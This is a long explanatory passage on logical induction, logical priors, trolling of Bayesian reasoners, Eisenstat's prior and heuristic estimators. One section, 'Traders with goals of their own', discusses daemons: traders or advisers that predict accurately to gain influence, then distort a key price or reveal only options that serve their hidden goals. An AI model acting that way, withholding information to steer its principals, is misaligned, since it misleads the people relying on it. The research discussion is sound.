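- If we treat "bit 1 is 1", "bit 2 is 1" and so on as basic sentences, the resulting prices form a logical inductor over the theory with no axioms.

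To apply this to arithmetic, we assign a bit to each sentence that isn't built from others with "and", "or" and "not". For instance, bit 1 could stand for "program g outputs 0 on input 7" and bit 2 for "program g outputs 1 on input 7". Each theorem rules out some strings, and we rescale the probabilities of the rest so they add up to 100%.

| First two bits | No theorems | After "not both" | After "at least one" as well |
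|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 20% | 25% | 0 |
| 01 | 30% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 30% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 11 | 20% | 0 | 0 |

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors are closed under conditioning. So if we condition each day's distribution on the theorems that PA's deductive process has output by then, we get a logical inductor over PA. Conditioning the same distributions on theorems of ZFC instead gives a logical inductor over ZFC.

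These conditional probabilities also improve on ratios of LIA's prices, because P_n is a probability distribution every day. The probabilities of φ and "not φ" given ψ therefore always add up to 100% if ψ has a positive probability.

A universal inductor's beliefs P_n change from day to day, so they aren't a fixed prior. Their limit P_∞ is fixed, but no program can compute it. It's unclear how much the limit depends on which universal inductor we choose. Any two versions of Solomonoff's predictor agree up to a constant factor, but Garrabrant left open whether the same is true of the limits of any two universal inductors.

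### The missing construction

Garrabrant said that a construction similar to LIA would produce a universal inductor but didn't write it out. LIA adjusts the price of each sentence separately, so its prices may not fit together as probabilities. A later forum post supplied a construction and closed a gap in the proof. On day n it works as follows:

1. Find the most distant bit that any trader in the pool refers to, say bit number m.
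2. Consider all probability distributions over the 2^m strings of length m, and treat the bits after m as fair coin tosses.
3. Convert the pool's orders into orders for single strings. For example, a share of "bit 1 is 1" is the same as one share of every string that starts with 1.
4. Add the number of shares ordered to each string's probability, then move to the nearest probability distribution.

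Brouwer's theorem implies that the last step leaves some distribution unchanged. If that distribution gives every string a positive probability, the pool's orders cancel out and it can't make money. The gap concerned distributions that give some strings probability 0, for which the pool may still be trading.

The pool can't profit there either. If it ordered more shares of another string than of a string s with positive probability, shifting a little probability from s to the other string would bring us closer to the target in step 4, so the distribution wouldn't be the nearest one. The pool must therefore order the same number of shares, c, of every string with positive probability, and at most c of any other.

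With two bits, the orders might be 3 shares each of 00, 01 and 11, and 1 share of 10, which has probability 0. This is the same as buying 3 shares of every string, which costs $3 and always pays $3, and selling 2 shares of 10 for nothing. The pool therefore loses $2 if the string starts with 10 and otherwise breaks even.

The patch makes universal inductors mathematically sound but not practical. If a trader mentions bit 300, the construction has to assign probabilities to about 2 × 10^90 strings.

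### Why they already know the digits of π

Universal inductors seem well suited to updateless decisions because they aren't committed to arithmetic until we condition them on theorems. One proposal splits an agent into two parts. The first collects theorems, and the second uses the universal inductor, not conditioned on those theorems, to choose a policy, which assigns an action to each possible list of theorems. The agent then applies the policy to the list it has collected.

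This fails because a universal inductor is uncertain about which theory is true, which is different from uncertainty about a program's output. Like the limiting beliefs of an ordinary logical inductor, P_∞ gives any string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives it, so it favors strings that short programs can print. A short program can print the digits of π, but strings that match π for a long time and then differ are usually much more complicated.

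Suppose bit k stands for "the kth binary digit of π is 1", and P_∞ gives every initial sequence of the true digits a probability of at least 2^(−100). As with the lamp that is always on, P_∞ can then give the true next digit a probability of 50% or less at most 100 times. Given the earlier digits, it assigns more than 50% to the true digit in every other case, although it has no axioms of arithmetic and no information about what the bits mean.

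This also happens before the limit. If we condition on the first n digits on day n, the probability of the right value for digit n² approaches 1 by provability induction, because a program can compute that digit in time polynomial in n.

In Garrabrant's game, suppose b is a digit of π that equals 0, and the universal inductor assigns a probability of 0.1% to b being 1.

| Policy | Expected payoff if 1 has probability 50% | Expected payoff if 1 has probability 0.1% |
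|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Take 5 if b is 0, and 10 if b is 1 | 0.0575 | 0.0051 |

The second policy looks better only if the value 1 has a probability above about 4.8%. If that probability is 0.1%, the agent takes 10, just as if it had updated on the digit. A predictor that bases its reward on what the agent does when such digits are 0 will then not reward the agent when they are 1.

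Universal inductors can still be useful if b depends on an undecidable sentence, such as "PA is consistent", because P_∞ remains uncertain about it and the agent can consider both possibilities. One defence of earlier research on uncertainty about theories is that it was meant as an analogy. An agent unsure what a halting oracle (a device that can tell whether any program halts) will output is in a similar position to one unsure what a long computation will output. The analogy fails for updateless decisions, because no program can print all of the oracle's answers, whereas a short program can print the digits of π.

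Researchers have since tried to make updateless decisions work for limited reasoners. Diffractor's ten-part sequence *UDT1.01* (2024) offers an algorithm for this and devotes one part to logical inductors and their implicit beliefs.

### Traders as hypotheses

Another place to look for a prior is the traders' wealth. If we treat each trader as a hypothesis and its share of the money as its probability, we might be able to describe the market as a Bayesian that updates these probabilities. Supporters of logical induction have said they would like such a description, and one already exists for Kelly bettors.

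In the market of Beygelzimer and colleagues, each trader's wealth changes exactly according to Bayes' rule. A trader's starting share of the wealth, w, is its prior probability, and its share after each result is its posterior probability. Log loss, the measure of error, is ln(1/p) when the market gave probability p to what happened. Over any number of rounds, and for any sequence of results, the market's total log loss exceeds that trader's by at most ln(1/w), which is about 13.8 for a trader that starts with a millionth of the money.

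They also simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors with equal wealth and fixed random beliefs about how often an event happens. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the distribution of wealth matched the posterior of a Bayesian who had started with a uniform prior. But when every trader staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount, the wealth after 150 rounds was spread more evenly than the posterior, and the price still overreacted to recent results. The price behaved roughly like an average that gives each round 4% less weight than the one after it.

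This makes an exact Bayesian description of LIA unlikely, because its traders can follow any efficient, continuous rule and needn't have a full set of beliefs. Timing is another obstacle. In the Kelly market, every bet pays out before the next round, so each trader's wealth is a definite number. In a logical inductor, a trader with ten shares of an unproved sentence has $10 in some plausible worlds and nothing in others. Its share of the wealth therefore isn't a single number that could serve as a probability, and it never becomes one if the sentence is undecidable.

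## What would make a logical prior good

A logical prior is a probability assignment that a reasoner holds before seeing any proofs and updates as proofs arrive. The logical induction criterion gives little help in choosing one. It determines the limiting probability of every sentence that the axioms prove or refute, but barely constrains the limiting probabilities of undecidable sentences.

### How little the criterion fixes

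Suppose we want a market's belief in "PA is consistent" to approach exactly 90%. We can get this by adding one trader to LIA's pool, with no budget limit. When the price of the sentence is p dollars, the new trader buys 0.9 − p shares, and it sells if that number is negative. LIA then sets prices in the usual way. The result is still a logical inductor, for these reasons:

- At 80 cents, the trader buys a tenth of a share. It gains 2 cents if PA is consistent and loses 8 cents if not. If we weight the two cases at 90% and 10%, the average is a gain of 1 cent. At any price, the average gain is (0.9 − p)², which is never negative.
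- LIA keeps the whole pool's gains below a dollar, and the other traders can lose at most two dollars between them. The new trader's total gain therefore stays below three dollars in every plausible world.
- Because its weighted average never falls below zero, its losses have a limit too. It can lose at most 33 cents if PA is consistent and $27 if not, so no other trader can win an unlimited amount from it.

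The price must also converge to 90 cents. If it settled at 80 cents, the new trader would gain about 2 cents a day in worlds where PA is consistent, and its total gain would pass three dollars after about 150 days.

The same method works for any finite list of undecidable sentences. Ten such sentences have up to 1,024 combinations of truth values that are consistent with PA. We can assign these combinations any positive rational probabilities that add up to 1, and build a logical inductor whose limiting probabilities are exactly the ones we assigned.

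The general theorem is about universal inductors, which are logical inductors over infinite bit strings. Their limits are dense under weak convergence. This means that for any target distribution, any finite list of prefixes and any margin of error, some universal inductor's limit gives each prefix on the list a probability within that margin of the target's.

Strong convergence requires the same of every event that has a probability, including events that depend on infinitely many bits. The limits are not dense under strong convergence. Take an infinite string W so complicated that no program, even by revising its guesses, can eventually settle on the correct value of each bit, and let the target give W probability 1. Every universal inductor's limit gives W probability 0. If some limit gave it more, W would have more than half of the probability among strings that share a long enough prefix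 with it. Each later bit of W would then be the value with the majority of the probability. Since a program can approximate the limit, its guesses could eventually settle on each bit of W, which contradicts the choice of W.

The choice of convergence matters mathematically, but weak convergence is closer to what a user of the theory cares about, because any actual disagreement about undecidable sentences involves only finitely many of them. The criterion can't settle such a disagreement unless one side is incoherent or completely certain.

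### A floor under simple sentences

The lower bound that Garrabrant and colleagues prove on the limiting belief in an unrefuted sentence φ, one of their Occam bounds, does favor simplicity to some extent:

P_∞(φ) ≥ C·2^(−κ(φ)),

where κ(φ) is again roughly the length in bits of φ's shortest program. The constant C is the same for all sentences but may differ between markets.

No single C works for every logical inductor. The construction above lets us build a logical inductor that gives an undecidable sentence with κ = 1,000 a limiting probability of 10^(−1000). Since 2^(−1000) is about 10^(−301), that inductor's C is at most about 10^(−699).

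The proof shows that a suitable C exists without calculating it. It uses a family of traders, one for each whole number k. Trader k buys up to k + 1 shares of any sentence whose price is below 2^(−κ)/(k + 1). It spends at most 2^(−κ) dollars on each sentence, and these amounts add up to at most a dollar. No program can compute κ exactly, but a trader can use estimates of 2^(−κ) that rise towards the true value. If some unrefuted sentence ends up below half that threshold, the trader gets all k + 1 shares and is at least k dollars ahead in some plausible world. If this happened for every k, a single trader could combine members of the family and exploit the market. So there is a k for which it never happens, and C = 1/(2k + 2) works.

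For LIA, the limit on each trader's profits lets us calculate the C that the proof guarantees. The combined trader uses the family members with k = j·2^j and gives each one weight 2^(−j), so it is at least j − 1 dollars ahead once member j succeeds. If the combined trader were number 20 in LIA's list, with a budget of one dollar, its profits would have to stay below 6,291,456 dollars. No member with j above about 6.3 million could then succeed, and the proof would guarantee a C of about 10^(−1,900,000). Better weights would improve this figure enormously, but it shows roughly how weak the theorem's guarantee is as it stands.

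The bound is also only a floor, so a market can give a 20-bit sentence a limiting probability of 0.1% and a 1,000-bit sentence 99%. It meaningfully constrains the market only over infinite lists of sentences, where it limits how fast probabilities can fall as the sentences become more complicated.

### The order of the traders

The list of traders is the nearest thing to a prior in LIA. All copies of trader k together can lose at most 2^(1−k) dollars, out of two dollars for the whole pool. Trader 1 therefore starts with half of the money, trader 2 with a quarter, trader 10 with about 0.1%, and trader 20 with about a millionth. Different programs can make the same trades, so the same strategy can appear in the list many times, and its starting wealth is the total across all those entries.

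For sentences that a proof will settle, the order mainly affects how long errors last, because traders that bet wrongly lose their money. For undecidable sentences, the order can have a permanent effect. The added trader could hold the price of PA's consistency at 90 cents forever, because no proof ever makes a trader lose money for betting on it either way.

Listing traders by program length, as in Solomonoff's theory, would make the order less arbitrary. But length depends on the programming language, and LIA's weights exaggerate small differences in position. Trader 1,000 starts with 2^1000 times as much money as trader 2,000, although its program may be only one bit shorter.

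### Traders with goals of their own

Some of the starting wealth might go to programs that reason well but pursue their own goals. AI safety researchers have used the word "daemon" for a part of a system that does this. In a logical inductor, a daemon would be a trader that makes accurate bets as long as they earn it money, then spends the money to distort one important price. The criterion doesn't exclude this, since a single distortion costs the trader only a finite amount.

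A toy example shows why accurate advice isn't enough. Agent A wants a rocket design. A design works if a hash function, which scrambles its input in a hard-to-reverse way, turns it into a string that starts with 100 zeros. A can easily check a design but would need about 10^30 attempts to find one that works. Adviser B knows two working designs, one of which also secretly serves B's goals.

| Design | Value to A | Value to B |
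|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Works, no hidden purpose | 1 | 1 |
| Works, serves B's goals | 0.9 | 1.1 |

B reveals only the design that serves its own goals. A confirms that the design works and accepts it, because 0.9 is better than nothing. If A could see everything B knows, A would choose the other design.

Traders are in a similar position to B, because they may compute facts that reach the market only through their trades. One reply is that the market runs the traders' programs itself, so a better algorithm could update on every fact those programs compute, leaving no trader with information the market lacks. This might fail if the most efficient way to learn some facts is to simulate an agent with other goals, and nobody can extract the facts from the simulation. One participant in the discussion thought the facts could probably be extracted, but that doing so would conflict with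 making the algorithm fast.

The forum post *Open question* asks whether the smallest circuit that performs a task can contain a daemon, and suggests a reason to hope not. If a daemon goes through complex reasoning to decide that it should predict well, a circuit that skips this reasoning and just predicts well would be smaller and could never decide to predict badly. The same idea supports listing short programs first, since a trader that does only the useful work should have a shorter program than one that also weighs its own goals. However, this assumes that we can separate the useful work from the daemon, which the post does not prove.

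For logical induction, the worry applies even if daemons don't exist, because the rich trader in the 5-and-10 example causes harm by following a fixed rule and has no goals.

### Pushing a Bayesian up and down

A natural alternative to a market is to condition one computable prior on each theorem as it arrives. Abram Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that a "troll" who chooses the order of the theorems can then push the reasoner's beliefs up and down forever.

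Take the earlier example, in which A and B start out unrelated at one half each, and suppose that B is in fact a theorem, though the reasoner doesn't know this. The troll could simply prove B, which would leave A at one half. Instead, it proves two implications, one at a time:

| Proved so far | A and B | A and not B | Not A and B | Not A and not B | Belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
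| "If A, then B" | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| "If not A, then B" as well | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Both implications are theorems because B is. Together they are equivalent to B, so the reasoner ends up with the same beliefs it would have had if the troll had proved B directly. In between, its belief in A dropped to a third because it had seen only one of the two implications.

The troll can also delay the matching implications. Each time it proves "if A, then B" for a new theorem B that has probability one half given A, the odds of A halve. The probability of A falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on, and is below 0.1% after ten theorems. Proving twenty suitable implications from "not A" then raises it above 99.9%.

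These updates are partly reasonable. Demski points out that learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox may reduce someone's belief in the axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory. The axiom implies that we can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. A surprising consequence is a reason for doubt, and the troll exploits this by always presenting another surprising consequence.

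The troll never runs out of suitable theorems. Suppose every theorem had a probability above one half given A. Every refutable sentence would have a probability below one half given A, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then separate theorems from refutable sentences by calculating these probabilities, and no program can do that. So some theorem B has a probability of at most one half given A, and learning "if A, then B" at least halves the odds of A. The updated beliefs are still computable, so the argument applies again after each update. The same argument works for "not A". The only other assumptions are that the reasoner's beliefs respect "and", "or" and "not", that no theorem has probability 0, and that A's probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

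A commenter asked what happens if the prover always follows one implication with its opposite. In the example, belief in A would then move only between one third and one half, which seems tolerable, but the reasoner would need some assurance that proofs will come in that order. Demski worried less about hostile provers than about reasoners who might mislead themselves by their choice of what to prove next. A troll can also distort beliefs about provable sentences, not just undecidable ones, by holding a belief near 0 until just before somebody proves the sentence.

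Demski had hoped to avoid such problems by conditioning on "B is provable" instead of on B. He thought a reasoner planning ahead would approve of updating this way, but a troll can manipulate this reasoner too. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he called the assumptions behind this result "highly questionable". His doubts don't affect the argument about the reasoner who conditions on B itself, because that argument doesn't use those assumptions.

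Another possible defense was that only a troll with far more computing power than its target could find the right theorems. Demski's *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* sketches an argument that trolling is fairly easy, because the troll can replace each implication that halves the odds with 69 that lower them by just 1% each.

### Eisenstat's prior

Demski also reported a suggestion that the reasoner should take the source of its information into account, as a customer should when a salesperson chooses which test results to report. Sam Eisenstat found a simple way to do something similar, which Demski described in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The prior is a distribution over the sequence of things that will be proved:

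1. Choose a computable distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability of being drawn.
2. Draw a sentence from μ. If it contradicts the sentences drawn so far, according to the rules for "and", "or" and "not", discard it and draw again.
3. Repeat this forever. The probability of A is the probability that A appears somewhere in the sequence.
4. When the nth proof arrives, condition on the nth sentence in the sequence being the one proved.

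A small example shows how the updates work. The language has only five sentences, A, "not A", B, "not B" and "if A, then B", and μ gives each of them 20%. Before any proofs, the probability of A is about 44%, which is below one half because drawing both "if A, then B" and "not B" rules out A. If the prover announces "if A, then B", the probability of A falls to 37.5%. If it then announces B, the probability rises to 50%.

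The prior still reacts to implications, but a troll can move the probability of A only within bounds. Until the announcements settle A, A could be the next sentence drawn, so its probability is at least μ(A). Likewise, not A could be drawn next, so the probability of A is at most 1 − μ(not A). In the five-sentence language, these bounds are 20% and 80%, no matter how many implications the troll proves.

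The probabilities also converge. Consider an undecidable sentence ψ and a large finite set of undecidable sentences that includes it. This set has finitely many combinations of truth values, so after some day the prover rules out no more of them. By then it has also settled nearly all the decidable sentences that μ is likely to draw. If the set is large enough, the sequence will almost certainly settle ψ before it reaches any other sentence that could matter, so later proofs barely affect the probability of ψ. The limit therefore depends only on which sentences the prover eventually proves, not on their order. If it proves all the theorems of PA, the limit is coherent and assigns each of them probability 1.

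This is a convincing answer to the original problem, since the method is computable and fully Bayesian. It has several weaknesses next to a logical inductor:

- A comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that the bounds protect few sentences. The values of μ add up to 1, so at most 99 sentences can have a value above 1%. A troll can push nearly all others from below 1% to above 99% and back before they converge.
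- The prior doesn't seem able to learn frequencies. Suppose a program outputs 1 on 90% of inputs, in no predictable pattern. A logical inductor's price for "the next output is 1" approaches 90 cents. Eisenstat's prior draws from the same μ however many outputs it has seen, so nothing pulls its belief towards 90%.
- Like the universal semimeasure, it gives probability 0 to all the theorems of PA being true together. Any computable prior must share this defect, because the semimeasure gives every event at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the computable prior gives it.
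- It expects the prover to settle every sentence eventually, including "PA is consistent", which a prover for PA never does.

The choice of μ is as arbitrary as the order of LIA's traders, and it similarly affects the limiting beliefs about undecidable sentences.

### Why swings are expensive for a market

A logical inductor doesn't need a model of the prover, because a trader can profit from price swings by buying low and selling high. If the price of A keeps moving between a third of a dollar and half a dollar, each swing multiplies the trader's money by 1.5. If this trader were number 20 in LIA and started with one dollar, the ceiling on its profits would allow at most 38 complete swings, whereas a Bayesian who conditions on each theorem has no such limit on how often its probability for A can swing.

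Unlike Eisenstat's bounds, which restrict how far a belief can move, LIA's ceiling restricts how often it can make a large move. The ceiling has a similar weakness, because it varies between sentences. A trader that trades on a complicated sentence needs a longer program and so probably comes later in the list of traders, which allows more swings. There is also no limit on how many days a misleading price can last between swings.

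The market gets this protection by giving up exact Bayesian updating. Demski at first thought there might be a real conflict here, because an agent that updates in some other way might want to switch to Bayes' rule, even though this would leave it open to trolls. Eisenstat's prior shows that a reasoner can avoid both problems if it conditions on the order of the proofs.

### Which standards fit together

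Several of the seventeen properties that Garrabrant and colleagues collected are standards for a good logical prior. A program should be able to approximate the prior, and the prior should give positive probability to every unrefuted sentence and to whole unrefuted theories with infinitely many axioms. The work on trolls adds the standard that the prior's beliefs should converge whatever the order of the proofs.

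*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), by Marcus Hutter and others, combines Gaifman's condition with positive probability for every sentence that isn't contradictory. It assigns probabilities to interpretations, which are complete descriptions of what the symbols refer to. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the interpretations that make it true. To add knowledge such as "this coin lands heads half the time", the paper suggests choosing, from the distributions that fit the new information, the one with the least relative entropy, a measure of how far it departs from the original. This is a sensible rule for revising a prior, but it needs a prior to start from.

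Four combinations of standards are known to be impossible:

| Standards that cannot all hold | How existing proposals respond |
|---|---|
| Gaifman's condition, coherence with PA, and a program that can approximate the probabilities | Hutter's proposal gives up the program, and logical inductors give up Gaifman's condition |
| A fixed computable prior, and positive probability for all of PA's axioms together | Eisenstat's prior gives up the second, and logical inductors have no fixed computable prior |
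| A computable prior conditioned on each theorem alone, and convergence for every order of proofs | Eisenstat's prior conditions on the order too, and logical inductors don't update by conditioning |
| Some probability for every list a program could announce, trust in the announcements, minimal consistency, and computability | Eisenstat's prior gives up the first, and a logical inductor's beliefs need not meet all four on any particular day |

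The last row helps explain why Eisenstat's prior learns so little from observations. The prior models the prover as a random source of consistent sentences. If it also assigned meaningful probability to the prover following a particular program, it could learn patterns in the proofs, but it would then no longer meet one of the other three standards.

Gaifman's condition is harder to drop than it may look, because Mercier and colleagues show that it follows from a natural assumption. If we consider only structures with a fixed domain, such as the ordinary whole numbers, every probability function that meets the basic rules also satisfies Gaifman's condition. So a reasoner that takes arithmetic to be only about the ordinary whole numbers can't have computable beliefs. A logical inductor avoids this by giving some probability to structures with extra, non-standard numbers.

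The 2026 paper by Mercier and colleagues is the most direct recent work on these conflicts, but it doesn't offer a prior that combines the standards. According to the paper, no computable probability function that follows the logical structure of PA in a natural way has yet been found. The impossibility results still leave open whether a computable prior over sequences of proofs could learn frequencies as well as a logical inductor does, without a separate hypothesis for every possible prover.

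## Estimating from arguments instead of markets

Logical inductors and logical priors change their probabilities as proofs arrive. Mathematicians also change theirs in response to good arguments that fall short of proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asks whether an algorithm could weigh such arguments.

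Christiano and colleagues start from a rule of thumb that the mathematician Terence Tao stated in 2012. If we have estimates for P(A) and P(B) and know nothing about how A and B are related, we guess that P(A and B) = P(A)·P(B), and revise the guess if someone points out a connection. They call this the presumption of independence.

### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. To estimate how many pairs there are below a billion, we can again treat a number near x as prime with probability about 1/ln x. If we presume that "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up over all x below a billion gives about 2.59 million pairs.

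Divisibility by small primes makes the two events dependent. If x is odd, so is x + 2, so the chance that both are odd is 1/2 rather than the 1/4 that independence would give, which doubles the estimate. x and x + 2 are never both multiples of 3, so the probability that neither is a multiple of 3 is 1/3. Independence would give (2/3)² = 4/9, so we multiply the estimate by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. For any odd prime p, the factor is (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)².

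| Primes taken into account | Factor for the latest prime | Estimated pairs below a billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.59 million |
| 2 | 2 | 5.19 million |
| 2 and 3 | 3/4 | 3.89 million |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 15/16 | 3.65 million |
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 35/36 | 3.55 million |
| All | | 3.43 million |

The actual number is 3,424,506, so the final estimate is very close. The point about odd numbers was valid, but on its own it raised the error from about 0.8 million to about 1.8 million. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues don't require every new argument to improve an estimate.

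An argument can also overturn an estimate completely. The same presumption suggests, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes of the form x and x + 1. But one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The original probability accounted for chance in how the primes are distributed, but not for the possibility that we had overlooked a connection.

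Proofs are much harder to find. The presumption of independence immediately suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes, but as of September 2026, the best proved result was that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录*, 2026).

### What an estimator has to do

A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and checks whether the proof is valid. Christiano and colleagues want a similar program, which they call a heuristic estimator, for arguments weaker than proofs. It takes a precisely defined quantity X and a set Π of arguments, and returns a best guess G(X | Π). If X is 1 when a sentence is true and 0 when it is false, the guess is a probability for that sentence. The estimator doesn't look for arguments itself, and its guess changes only when someone adds one.

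The authors propose six rules:

- Constants: G(c | Π) = c for any number c.
- Linearity: G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π).
- Respect for proofs: for any proof that X ≥ 0, there is an argument π such that G(X | Π) ≥ 0 whenever Π contains π.
- Irrelevant arguments: adding an argument that has no bearing on X leaves G(X | Π) unchanged.
- Order: rearranging or repeating the arguments makes no difference.
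- Presumption of independence: if nothing in Π relates X to Y, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π)·G(Y | Π).

The rules about irrelevance and independence are informal, because nobody has defined when an argument "has a bearing on" a quantity or "relates" two quantities. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that satisfies all six rules.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* illustrates the intended behavior with the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Before any calculation, each digit should be estimated at 4.5, so the estimate of their sum is 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the next digit is 4 lowers it to 90. Once all twenty digits are proved, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

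### Reasons and track records

Suppose the first ten of those digits were all 9. A logical inductor's traders could make money by betting on more 9s, and the price of "the next digit is 9" would tend to rise if such runs kept occurring. The estimator Christiano and colleagues have in mind would raise its estimate to 135 but still count each remaining digit as 4.5 until someone gave a reason why these digits should be high. They call this kind of estimator deductive, and call learning from a run of examples inductive.

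They place logical induction on the inductive side. They write that a logical inductor wouldn't raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture because somebody noticed the argument from independence, but would eventually learn to trust such arguments after seeing them predict well. For instance, a trader could compute the estimates in the table and bet on how many twin primes fall in various ranges. As computations settled these bets, the trader would gain money and influence.

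This description is fair for long lists of claims that proofs will settle, but it is too generous to logical induction for a single conjecture. If PA neither proves nor refutes the twin prime conjecture, there is a logical inductor whose probability for it converges to 1%, however much money traders have made by counting twin primes.

A conjecture's good track record can mislead. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, and for more than two centuries nobody found one. But the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly, and Noam Elkies found one in 1988. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

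Arguments can also produce wrong estimates. For a³ + b³ = c³, the same method predicts infinitely many solutions, with about three among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen about 5% of the time if the prediction were right. The method fails here because an algebraic identity generates every large solution from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Without that argument, a deductive estimator would keep predicting infinitely many solutions, while a reasoner who learned from the failed searches would become doubtful.

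Christiano and colleagues accept that real reasoning needs both deduction and induction. They say that if twin primes stopped appearing beyond some point, we should eventually stop betting on more of them, whatever the argument from independence suggests. They concentrate on deduction because they think it is simpler and that researchers have neglected it. They also want to know why a statement is true, which a thousand successful examples don't explain.

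### Which complaints this would answer

A working estimator would answer the objection that LIA gives no weight to reasons. A new argument would change the estimate as soon as someone supplied it, without a trader first having to make money from it. The estimator would not need a list of traders whose arbitrary order determines their starting wealth, and no money would be tied up for 2^n days waiting for a proof. An estimator also works on whatever question we give it, whereas LIA can't concentrate on the one question that matters for a decision.

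Somebody still has to find the arguments. The estimator doesn't help choose which argument to look for next, and none of the six rules guarantees that an estimate will be accurate by a given date. The rules also don't cover what would follow from a falsehood.

The estimator would do worse than a logical inductor when someone selects the arguments. A logical inductor's prices converge whatever order the theorems arrive in. Christiano and colleagues show that a reasonable estimator's guesses need not. Consider the sum

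X = f(1)/1^(2/3) + f(2)/2^(2/3) + f(3)/3^(2/3) + …,

where f(k) is +1 if the kth binary digit of π is 1, and −1 if it is 0. If the digits behave like coin tosses, X is finite and has a standard deviation of about 1.9. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity. By revealing only digits that are 1, someone could drive the estimate up to 100 with about 150,000 digits. They could then drive it down to −100 by revealing only zeros, and repeat this forever.

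Letting two people argue opposite sides doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each f(k) is instead +2 with probability one third and −1 otherwise, which still averages zero. The person arguing for a high value gains twice as much from each term they reveal as their opponent does, so the estimate goes to infinity even if the two take turns. A proof that the quantity lies between −1 and 1 doesn't help either, because the paper constructs such a quantity whose estimate can still swing between the two ends. According to the paper, these failures probably occur only for badly behaved quantities, but it isn't yet known which quantities those are.

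If we presume that each of the infinitely many possible proofs from the set-theory axioms ZFC has some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, ZFC will seem almost certainly inconsistent. Christiano and colleagues suggest that an estimator might recover by treating a proof that a good argument exists as a reason in itself. For example, ZFC proves that each finite set of its own axioms is consistent, and it also proves that such proofs always exist. They call this discussion speculative, and it is hard to assess without an actual estimator.

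### Estimates that come out impossible

Their best attempt at an estimator, cumulant propagation, estimates the average output of a formula with random inputs by working through the formula one operation at a time. An argument is a list of correlations to track along the way, including correlations among three or more quantities. The method treats all other correlations as zero.

It satisfies every rule except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the covariance of X with Y and of Y with Z is 0.9. If the argument leaves out the covariance of X with Z, the method takes it to be 0. Its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

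1 + 4 + 1 − 4·0.9 − 4·0.9 + 2·0 = −1.2,

although a square can't be negative.

In this case a better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9·0.9 = 0.81, which gives 0.42. For correlations among larger groups of quantities, the authors knew of no repair that avoids an exponential amount of computation. Replacing −1.2 with 0 would discard everything the argument had established and break the linearity rule in other cases.

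Combining two arguments can be just as hard. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* considers the average product of n correlated normal variables, a sum with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. For 40 variables, there are about 3 × 10^23 terms. An argument may have a structure that lets us add up a huge number of these terms quickly. If two arguments each do this, the obvious way to merge them requires knowing how many terms they have in common. The paper proves that computing this overlap is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle, which nobody expects to be possible with a fast algorithm. The result covers only weighted sums of the two estimates, but the paper conjectures that accurate merging is intractable in general.

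### Errors that the estimator could have predicted

The same paper proposes a further standard, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. One version, called iterated estimation, says that if Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the example with square roots, an estimator that has seen no arguments should expect its estimate to be 90 after it sees the digit for √101. If it expected 92, it should already have moved to 92. A stronger property, error orthogonality, says that its other estimates shouldn't help predict the error either. For sets Π₁ and Π₂ that are both part of Π,

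G((Y − G(Y | Π))·G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

These conditions may be too easy to meet. A program could meet them by detecting any question about its own future estimate and answering with its current estimate, without reasoning any better. A logical inductor also learns to trust its later prices, but this follows from its resistance to exploitation and requires no special rule for such questions.

The paper therefore considers an external test, which requires an estimator's errors to be uncorrelated with given predictors across a family of problems. Besides the difficulty of merging, it describes a case in which the test conflicts with common sense. The permanent of a matrix is a sum of products of its entries, so it must be positive when every entry is positive. An estimator that passed the test sometimes gave negative estimates for such matrices, while a more natural estimator avoided this but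 failed the test. The paper concludes that this approach is unlikely to succeed.

### Does every surprising truth have a reason?

Heuristic estimation can work well only if there are enough good arguments to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that, among the primes up to a given number, those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 usually slightly outnumber those that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians later explained that primes and their powers together should split evenly between the two remainders. The square of every odd prime leaves remainder 1, so slightly more of the primes themselves should leave remainder 3.

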